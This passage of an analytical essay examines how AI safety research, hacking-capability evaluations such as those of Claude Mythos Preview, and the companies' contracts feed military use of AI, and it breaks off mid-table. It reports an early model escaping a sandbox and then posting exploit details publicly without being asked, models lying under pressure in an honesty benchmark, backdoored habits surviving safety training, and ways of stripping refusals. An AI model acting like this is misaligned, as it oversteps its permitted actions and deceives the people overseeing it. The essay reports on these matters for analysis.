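Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at an average of 67.5%, so the first three benchmarks are hardly distinguishable from these tests. Ren and colleagues put about half of the safety benchmarks they examined in this group. A company can raise its score on such benchmarks just by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

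This shows that more capable models score better on a benchmark, but not that working on the benchmark makes models more capable, so it doesn't measure capability externalities directly. To measure them directly, researchers would have to apply a safety method to one model and test its safety and capability before and after, much as Ouyang and colleagues did when they found the alignment tax.

Later work supports the idea that safety does not always rise with capability, and shows how much the result depends on the measure. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. They asked each model a factual question neutrally, to establish what it believed, and then put it in a situation that gave it a reason to say something else. They counted an answer that contradicted the model's belief as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more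 computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87%) but less honest under pressure (−60%).

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One test asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time gets 0.69 under the test's usual scoring, higher than five of the 21 real models. In the first nine models, the ability to recognise harmless records seemed to be closely related to general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.85, but the correlation fell to 0.16 with 20 models. This drop is a reason for some caution about the exact figures in *Safetywashing*, which are based on 26 models, all now old.

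### Obedience and refusal

A training method can determine whether an army can use a model's abilities, even if it doesn't change them. The effect depends on whether the method trains the model to do what its operator wants or to refuse some requests no matter who the operator is.

RLHF can train a model to follow harmful instructions or to refuse them. InstructGPT usually followed instructions, even harmful ones, and when told to be as biased as possible it wrote more toxic text than an untuned model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the same technique could teach a model to refuse. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to be helpful and then, in a second round, to be harmless. A tester who had access between the two rounds posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress. The model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. OpenAI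 never meant to release that version, but it shows how much a model's refusal of harmful requests can depend on a late round of training.

Training for obedience helps any army, good or bad. It protects civilians from accidents, because an obedient targeting system is more likely to spare a hospital that its commander wants to spare. But it doesn't protect them from a commander who wants to hit the hospital. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", the principal being whoever the system is aligned with. Principled refusal can help with this problem by preserving some of the human check on repressive governments that Amodei fears losing.

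For the same reason, a model's refusals can hinder an army. CNAS notes that developers have usually trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while military and intelligence work often requires withholding information, deceiving an enemy and using force. CNAS wants models that do these things only when authorised. Developers have partly moved towards this with written specifications, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, that set out whose instructions take priority and what the limits are. Some military buyers would go further, and contract terms have included the phrase "minimal refusal rates".

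Whether a model's refusals last depends on who controls the model. If an army uses it on the developer's servers, the developer decides what it refuses, but an army that has the weights can train the refusals away or pay a contractor to do it.

Most other safety research is nearer to obedience than to refusal, though some of it is hard to place.

Interpretability is useful to anyone who has the model. A developer can use it to find hidden deception, and an army can use it to check that a targeting system is responding to the vehicle and not to the trees behind it. It may also help people weaken a model's refusals. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the parts of a model associated with noticing that it was being tested, and the model then behaved worse. Researchers who can find and suppress one tendency can probably do the same to others, including the tendency to refuse.

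Robustness can mean coping with unfamiliar or misleading inputs, which every army wants because its enemies use camouflage and decoys. It can also mean resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Resistance to jailbreaks protects whatever rules the developer has set, so it stops soldiers from bypassing a civilian model's ban on weapons work and also stops an enemy from making a military model disobey its orders.

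The military value of training a model to be honest depends on whom it is honest with. Commanders want a model that reports its mistakes to them. But some tests in *The MASK Benchmark* involve writing material that would deceive other people, and a model that passed them all would not write false statements for a ministry's propaganda office. Honesty towards the operator is a form of obedience, but a military customer may want to remove a model's principle of being honest with everyone.

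### Armed forces as funders and customers

Militaries have paid for safety research for years, mainly the kinds that make systems reliable. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, ran a programme on explainable AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can understand. Another DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, supported defences against inputs designed to fool a model.

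In October 2019 CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, published a plan for making the Navy's AI safe. CNA complained that safety looked like "the forgotten stepchild of ethics" because the Pentagon was drawing up ethical principles but had taken few practical steps against civilian casualties, friendly fire and accidental escalation. The plan divided the risks into two groups. Some, such as bias, belong to AI in general, and the Navy would have to work on them with companies and universities. Others come from particular military uses, such as autonomous weapons and software that advises commanders, and the Navy could study those in its own exercises.

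Larry Lewis, a researcher at CNA, made the strategic case for safe military AI in War on the Rocks' *AI Safety*. He argued that precision weapons had reduced civilian casualties and so given the United States more freedom to act and more legitimacy. He thought safe AI could do the same and would make allies more willing to fight alongside American systems. Drawing on an analysis of more than 1,000 incidents, he suggested protective uses such as software that recognises hospitals before an attack. This work is both safety research in the ordinary sense and military AI, so separating the two completely would mean giving it up.

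In 2026 DARPA also funded a small pilot that offered each of six alignment researchers a team of engineers for two weeks, to test ideas that might otherwise go untried. Some in the field object to helping any military control its AI. The usual reply is that the Pentagon will build these systems anyway, and will build worse ones without help. That reply is fair if the danger is an accident, but not if it is deliberate misuse, because a more controllable system is what a misuser needs.

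### Alignment as a military advantage

*You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) later made a stronger version of Lewis's argument. It compared a misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad. China would gain nothing by building such a system first, the article argued, so safety is part of national power rather than a burden on it.

Rosenblatt (2025) made this case in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, just after Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris to think about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. Rosenblatt's main example is RLHF, which the leading laboratories use because they could not compete without it. Rosenblatt argues that some alignment methods have a "negative tax", meaning that they make models both safer and better. The state should therefore fund neglected alignment research as DARPA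 funds risky technology, Rosenblatt argues, and favour companies that adopt the results. Rosenblatt's company, AE Studio, stands to gain from this policy because it does such research and ran DARPA's pilot.

The evidence for the negative tax is mixed. Of the ten papers that Rosenblatt lists, several mainly report better results in mathematics, reasoning or planning. By the standard of *Safetywashing*, these are capability research labelled as safety research. Companies also have good reason to fund such work themselves, as Guest and colleagues point out, so public money would add least there. Rosenblatt could answer that the proposal is for unusual ideas that companies ignore, but a competitive advantage from those is much harder to promise.

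CNAS has a better argument for public funding, because it starts from what companies neglect. It says that armed forces have so far held back from using AI for the most serious tasks mainly because the models were not good enough, and that trust will become the main obstacle as the models improve. It argues that companies competing for customers will invest too little in this problem, so DARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies and the National Science Foundation should fund alignment research. Congress has created some demand for this work by requiring the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing models and the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing them before purchase. The Pentagon itself seems less convinced, as its AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

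If CNAS is right about trust, though, progress in alignment will remove a current restraint on military AI. Today's systems often work with limited data, in closed environments and without authority to carry out decisions. CNAS expects there to be pressure to loosen these limits as models improve, and confidence in the models' alignment would justify loosening them. Guest and colleagues warn of a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for everyone else. This seems especially likely in war, where many of the people at risk are on the other side and have no say.

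### Choosing research that adds little capability

Some kinds of safety research advance capability more than others. Guest and colleagues want governments and charities to favour work that greatly reduces large risks but makes models only slightly more useful. Their candidates include training models not to seek power, detecting when a system behaves in an unfamiliar way, some research on honesty, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to study. Where a finding would help both safety and capability, they suggest sometimes sharing it only with people who work on safeguards, though they admit this would make the finding harder for other scientists to check.

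Sorting research in this way is possible but unreliable. Reviewers of their paper disagreed with some of the examples. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked about research priorities, worried that even learning to predict future models' abilities might help people build dual-use capabilities and so cancel the benefit to safety. Correlations like those in *Safetywashing* offer a partial check that is better than intuition, but they exist only for fields with benchmarks.

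For anyone concerned about military use, the larger problem is that research can add little capability and still be very useful to an army. A navy would want to know when one of its drones starts behaving strangely, and a general would much prefer a model that doesn't seek power for itself. Choosing research with low capability externalities may keep a researcher from speeding up the race between developers, but it won't keep the results out of military systems.

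Safety research that armies could not use for their own purposes would have to focus on refusals that survive both clever prompts and retraining. An experiment cited by CNAS gives some reason to think that trained behaviour can be made to last. Anthropic trained hidden harmful habits into models, and ordinary safety training failed to remove them. But an army that found a refusal it could neither predict nor remove would have good reason to treat it as sabotage and buy a different model.

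## Claude Mythos and tests of hacking ability

Safety researchers also design dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would be harmful if misused. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. An army could also use what some of these tests produce, even though testing adds nothing to a model's abilities. The most convincing way to show that a model can break into real software is to have it find a way in, which the tester can then use as well.

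The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The company decided not to offer the model to the public, largely because of its hacking ability.

### How the tests work

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could abuse, and an exploit is a program or input that abuses it. Attackers have to find a vulnerability and build an exploit for it. Defenders mainly need to find and fix vulnerabilities, though a working exploit helps them confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

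The simplest tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with known weaknesses, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level challenges set by Britain's AI Security Institute. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

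A real attack takes many steps across many computers, so the institute also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

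Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence about well-defended targets. Failures are also hard to interpret. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, of an industrial system, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites a further result from the institute in which the version that Anthropic gave its partners completed it in three of ten attempts.

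Anthropic had largely run out of artificial tests. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges it was given from a public collection, on every attempt. Tests based on published flaws have another problem, because a model may have read about the flaws in training. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, therefore had the model search widely used programs for flaws that nobody had reported, which it couldn't have remembered from training.

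The search found thousands of flaws that the model rated as high or critical in severity. Contractors checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the rating in 89% of them. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs that found it and several dozen other flaws cost less than $20,000.

The change in exploits was larger. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model adds that nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, and that the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. Mythos Preview still did much better than older models when the testers removed those two flaws.

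### What a test leaves behind

Carlini and colleagues count the discovery of real flaws as an advantage of their method, because the software's makers can then repair them. But when they published, the makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Anthropic therefore knew of thousands of unrepaired flaws in software used worldwide. For some of them, it published cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that will let it prove later what it had found and when. An intelligence agency trying to break into foreign networks would want the same collection. Anthropic was reporting the flaws to the people who could fix them, which an agency might not do.

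Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing software. So the model had the ability before anyone measured it. Testing revealed the ability and also uncovered real software flaws, and a military could use both the knowledge and the flaws. A capture-the-flag challenge provides only the knowledge, because the testers already know the weaknesses. Measuring the danger therefore gives testers new means of attack only when the test uses real software, but developers rely on such tests more as the artificial ones become too easy.

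Tests of hacking ability can also make exploits public. Anthropic describes a test in which an early version of the model was told to escape from a sealed-off computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic could not easily allow defensive uses of the model while blocking attacks, because both begin with the same requests. Its monitoring software sorts worrying uses into three groups. Writing a computer worm is "prohibited", developing an exploit is "high risk dual use", and looking for vulnerabilities is "dual use". Security teams have good reasons to do the last two, so Anthropic chose which users to trust with the model and did not block their flagged requests.

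Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave Claude Mythos to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could search their own systems for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, under terms that restricted the partners to defensive work. Anthropic's own safety policy did not require any of these steps. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the model's skill at building complete attacks concerned them most, more than its skill at finding flaws.

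Some critics suspected that claims about Mythos Preview's hacking ability were marketing. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Since most of the tests measure exploit development, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill.

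The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In the software curl, which other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Its advantage for defenders may lie mostly in judging which flaws matter. If so, the clearest advance was in the skill that attackers need more, which is a good reason to restrict the model and for a military to want it.

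On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Ordinary customers got most of the model's abilities two months after the first defenders did, but they could not freely use its hacking skills. In October Anthropic set up three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for.

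### Export controls in June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreigners access to either model. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the department used national security export controls and that Anthropic shut off both models that night.

American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export, even inside the United States. The order therefore covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic had no good way to sort its users by nationality, so Americans lost access to the models too. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed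 the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would restore access the next day. By then Anthropic had agreed to measures against the misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong people.

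The government had taken two commercial products off the world market with one letter. Its public condition for their return was better safeguards, which suggests that it feared misuse more than it wanted the models for itself, though other parts of the government did want them.

### Military interest in Mythos

By this time the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after a contract dispute and was trying to remove the company's products. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that collects foreign intelligence, was nevertheless using Mythos Preview. The sources did not make clear how the NSA was using the model, but most other organisations with access were using it to search their own systems for flaws.

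The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, soon confirmed that the department was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the government while it prepared to drop Anthropic, according to OODA Loop's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic’s Mythos to patch cyber gaps*. At the same event, Michael said that Anthropic would not be a Pentagon vendor but that Mythos was a "national security moment", MeriTalk reported. In June a US official disclosed that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems during a government test, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026).

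Evidence of offensive use is weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's reporting, describes about six Anthropic engineers working at the NSA to adapt Mythos for intelligence work. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) connects their work with offensive operations. Neither source could confirm that the agency had used the model in a live attack. Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

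Anthropic had never ruled out offensive hacking by the state. As of January 2026, its usage policy for military customers permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This policy was looser than the rules for companies in Glasswing, which had to stick to defence. In August Judge Rita Lin noted that the government was still discussing collaboration on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts". She took this as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models.

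### A head start for defenders or an asset for the state

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the end. They compare Mythos with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues admit that the transition may be rough, and they want defenders to have the better tools first.

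The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders can install repairs, because finding flaws in a system that nobody can update mostly helps attackers. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, hoped such models would cut the time needed to fix bad code from days or weeks to minutes or seconds. But according to DefenseScoop, she also acknowledged that the department has many old systems to upgrade.

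Some evidence fits the less hopeful reading, that a safety test shows a government which model to claim. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in late April the NSA had Mythos but CISA, the civilian agency that protects federal networks, did not. That is odd if the aim was purely to put defenders first, although the NSA has networks to defend as well. Anthropic also encouraged the strategic interpretation. When it announced Glasswing, it disclosed that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials, and it presented the capabilities shown in testing as another reason for democracies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

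Both readings are probably right. The tests did not create the model's skill, and Michael expects rival companies to develop it anyway, so keeping the results secret would have delayed the government's interest by months at most. It would also have left defenders unprepared. A developer can't warn the public about a dangerous ability without drawing the armed forces' attention to it, but the warning still seems worth giving.

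### Removing the material from training

A developer could instead try not to create the skill. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor scored 33%.

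Removing the documents doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. This is what we would expect if Carlini and colleagues are right that hacking skill comes mostly from general ability. A model that reads code closely and tests its guesses can work out much of what the missing documents would have taught it. To remove the rest of the hacking skill, a developer would probably have to make the model worse at programming, which many customers pay for.

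The 9.5-point drop on one test may understate how much the removal weakened the hardest skills, because scores near the top of a scale can hide large differences, as Epoch AI found when it compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Removing knowledge also has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because anyone who wants the knowledge back has to supply it, whereas training away a refusal recovers an ability the model already has. This matters for Kimi K3.1 Pro because Moonshot published its weights in November.

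An army could easily supply the missing knowledge because it has its own hackers and records of past attacks, and can use both to train a downloaded model. Removing hacking material from training data may therefore hold back a criminal with little expertise, but it can't do much to stop a capable state from adapting a civilian model for attacks.

Removing dangerous knowledge might work better for biological weapons, where more of the danger comes from particular facts and laboratory techniques that a model can't work out from general skill. But a state with a weapons programme would already have those facts, so the removal would mainly protect against people who don't.

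### Tests with secret answers

Tests of nuclear and biological knowledge are harder to mark than hacking tests. An exploit either works or doesn't, but nobody can responsibly build a weapon to check a model's instructions, so the examiner has to know the correct answers already. A good set of questions and answers would therefore be a partial guide to making the weapon. In the nuclear case, American law makes much of the relevant information secret, no matter who writes it down, so a company cannot simply hire physicists to write a thorough exam and publish it.

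Testers use indirect measures to work around this. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked experts to probe the model's knowledge of biology and ran "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as planning laboratory work on a virus. It also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new ones low, with substantial uncertainty. Outsiders can only partly check such conclusions, because the details they would need are themselves dangerous.

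Some of the tests also require a dangerous version of the model. Anthropic's assessment draws on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because refusals would hide the model's abilities. The company therefore has to build and guard a version close to what a military buyer who dislikes refusals would ask for.

Secrecy also makes developers dependent on the state. The people with the clearance to write and grade a full nuclear test for AI models mostly work for governments, often for the same agencies that maintain the weapons. Those agencies can stop cooperating for reasons unrelated to safety. In February 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear warheads, then told its teams to pause work involving the company's models and sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

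## Google, OpenAI and the end of the pledges against military work

AI companies can also try to keep their work out of war by refusing certain customers or uses. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, and until 2024 OpenAI's terms banned all military use of its models. By the end of April 2026, both companies had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

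### Project Maven

Google's promise came out of a dispute over drone video. In April 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Bob Work, created Project Maven to bring machine learning into the armed forces quickly. In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work gave the project its first task, which was to help analysts with drone footage from the campaign against Islamic State.

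The analysts had millions of hours of video and could not keep up. Maven's software would search the footage for 38 classes of objects and alert an analyst when it found one. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Cukor said AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". He also said the Pentagon could build such a system only with commercial partners.

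Google won a Maven contract in September 2017 and tried to keep it quiet by working through another contractor. After journalists revealed the deal in March 2018, the company said its technology was for "non-offensive uses only", Global News reported. The distinction was thin. The software identified objects in video and did not fire weapons itself, but according to The Intercept (2018), the Pentagon wanted the analysis to aim its bombing better.

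More than 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, as Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported. The employees had made Google give up work that executives had expected to grow to $250 million a year, though the executives had played the contract down as worth only $9 million.

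Project Maven continued without Google. According to Toh and Mullins's *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026), Palantir, a data-analysis company, quickly took over Google's contract, and Microsoft and Amazon also worked on the project. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the armed forces. The system now uses data from sensors, data brokers and the web to make targeting recommendations, and American forces have used it for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

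### What Google promised

Later in June 2018, Google published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for any technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. But it said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

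A promise about a technology's principal purpose is easy to apply to a missile guidance system. It is harder to apply to Maven, because software that recognises objects is not itself a weapon, though it may well "directly facilitate" injury. It is harder still to apply to a general-purpose language model, whose principal purpose is not to injure anyone, even if an officer uses it to draw up a list of targets. Google could therefore argue that selling such a model to the Pentagon was consistent with the wording of its pledge, if not with what the protesting employees thought they had won.

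### Thiel's charge

Google's decision to leave Maven also led people who worried about China to see the company as disloyal. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then America's most senior military officer, told senators that companies working in China gave its armed forces an indirect benefit, and added that "indirect" might be too mild a word (IEEE Spectrum, *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*). In a speech that July, Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind and a co-founder of Palantir, asked whether Chinese intelligence had infiltrated Google and spoke of a "seemingly treasonous decision" to work with the Chinese military and not the American one, according to Government Executive's *When Trump Threatens Google, Here's What He Doesn't Get* (2019).

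Thiel set out the argument more carefully two weeks later in a newspaper article, *Good for Google, Bad for America* (2019). He argued that existing AI is powerful because of its use in mundane tasks such as computer vision and data analysis, which help any army gather intelligence and attack networks. "A.I. is a military technology," he wrote. Google had opened an AI laboratory in Beijing in 2017 and announced the next year that it would leave Maven. Since China had a policy of military-civil fusion, Thiel concluded that Google was sharing a military technology with a rival while withholding it from its own country.

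Google answered that it did not work with the Chinese military, as Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported. President Trump promised to look into the matter, but his treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, soon said that he and Trump had done so and knew of no Google work with the Chinese government that raised concerns (Engadget, *White House*, 2019). Lawfare, a website on national security law, found little merit in the allegation and argued that American companies had thrived abroad because their government did not tell them whom to work with. Thiel also had an interest in the outcome, because his company sold software to the government and took over the contract that he criticised Google for ending.

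So there was no good evidence that Google worked for the Chinese military. The claim about indirect benefit is harder to dismiss, because basic research from Beijing could reach the Chinese army by many routes. But published research from California could reach it too, and Thiel's argument doesn't explain why the laboratory's location matters so much. He also overstated military-civil fusion when he said it required all research done in China to be shared with the army. If it did, the army would have little need for the thousands of contracts that CSET examined.

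Thiel himself called AI dual-use, so his argument falls short of his slogan and supports only the weaker conclusion that a company at the frontier can't avoid producing things that armies want. Google's management said something similar six years later.

### Two reversals

OpenAI changed its rules first. Its terms of use explicitly prohibited "military and warfare" applications until 2024, when the company deleted the phrase. Several OpenAI employees told reporters that in 2023, while the ban was still in place, the Pentagon could access OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which had a licence to sell them and did not apply the same policy (TechRadar).

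Google removed its promises about weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Its announcement, *Responsible AI*, which Fortune (2025) attributes to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and the Google executive James Manyika, gave two main reasons. The first was that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology as pervasive as the mobile phone. The second was the global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that "democracies should lead" and that companies and governments with democratic values should build AI that supports national security.

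The first reason explains why a promise about purposes had become hard to apply, but a company can sell a general-purpose model and still decline to design weapons. Competition between states, the argument Aschenbrenner and Amodei had made the year before, explains why Google dropped the promise. Google now says that it will follow widely accepted principles of international law and ask whether each project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. It also considers whether a project needs custom development or relies on widely available technology. Google makes these judgements case by case, so an outsider would find it much harder to show that the company had broken its word.

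### The contracts of July 2025

Five months later, Google and OpenAI signed contracts with the Pentagon, as did Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The public learned little about the terms until September 2026, when a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced more than 400 heavily redacted pages. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes them.

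Each contract was worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They would also advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and take part in simulated crises with its staff. In return, they could receive briefings on military operations and threats to guide how they developed their technology. Google was to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and hold seminars on "responsible AI".

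Some of what the Pentagon bought was safety work, or close to it. Under the contracts, the companies do "risk forecasting": they predict what dangers their next models might bring so that the Pentagon can reduce them and "avoid strategic surprise". Such forecasts are useful both for preventing accidents and for planning against an enemy, and both purposes appear in the same sentence of the contracts. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. In her view, their forecasts have so far offered little evidence and focused on risks that suit them, such as an arms race.

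The contracts with all four companies also mention refining models for "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks this casts doubt on the limits that some of the companies later announced. She may be right, but an autonomous system need not be a weapon, and the redactions in the contracts make it impossible to tell what the phrase covers.

### OpenAI on classified networks

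In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to move these tools onto its classified networks and to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not agree without two exceptions. On 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal between his company and the Pentagon, a few hours after publicly backing Anthropic's stand (Fortune (2026)).

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines". The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI says it can enforce these limits because its models run only on cloud servers, with safety software the company controls, and because its own security-cleared engineers and alignment researchers are involved. The company argues that nobody could build its models into a weapon without a constant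 connection to those servers.

The contract language that OpenAI published is weaker than the red lines. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control, the clause does not prohibit such use. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen it, but the published sentence on human control does not include a date.

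The rules on surveillance became stricter after heavy criticism, including customer boycotts and dissent among OpenAI's staff. Altman admitted that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. The public has seen only excerpts of the contract, and The Intercept (2026) complained at the time that readers had to take Altman's word for the rest.

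None of the three red lines covers an officer who asks a model which building to bomb and then decides to bomb it. The weapon is not autonomous, because a person makes that decision. The way armed forces use language models today is much closer to this kind of advice than to autonomous weapons.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for an airstrike. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), an expanded contract from the lawsuit documents, labeled P00003, would have OpenAI test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The contract defines these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The contract does not specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

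It is disputed whether OpenAI agreed to this. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. When The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

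OpenAI says that it "has never agreed" to such wording. By its account, the Pentagon proposed the clause in a draft, OpenAI rejected it and the Pentagon took it out. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would also be true if a later version had replaced one that contained it. The version of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case.)

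By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. The evidence that OpenAI agreed is a government lawyer's statement, which the government no longer stands by, and a signed page that may refer to a different text. The Pentagon could settle the question by releasing the final contract.

Khlaaf thinks minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". That is possible, but a developer can train a model to refuse very little and still monitor its use with separate software, one of the protections OpenAI says it kept.

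### Google's classified deal

Google followed at the end of April 2026. Its contract is classified, so the terms are known from press reports, mainly from The Information. The terms appear to give Google less control than OpenAI has.

| | OpenAI, as it describes its contract | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
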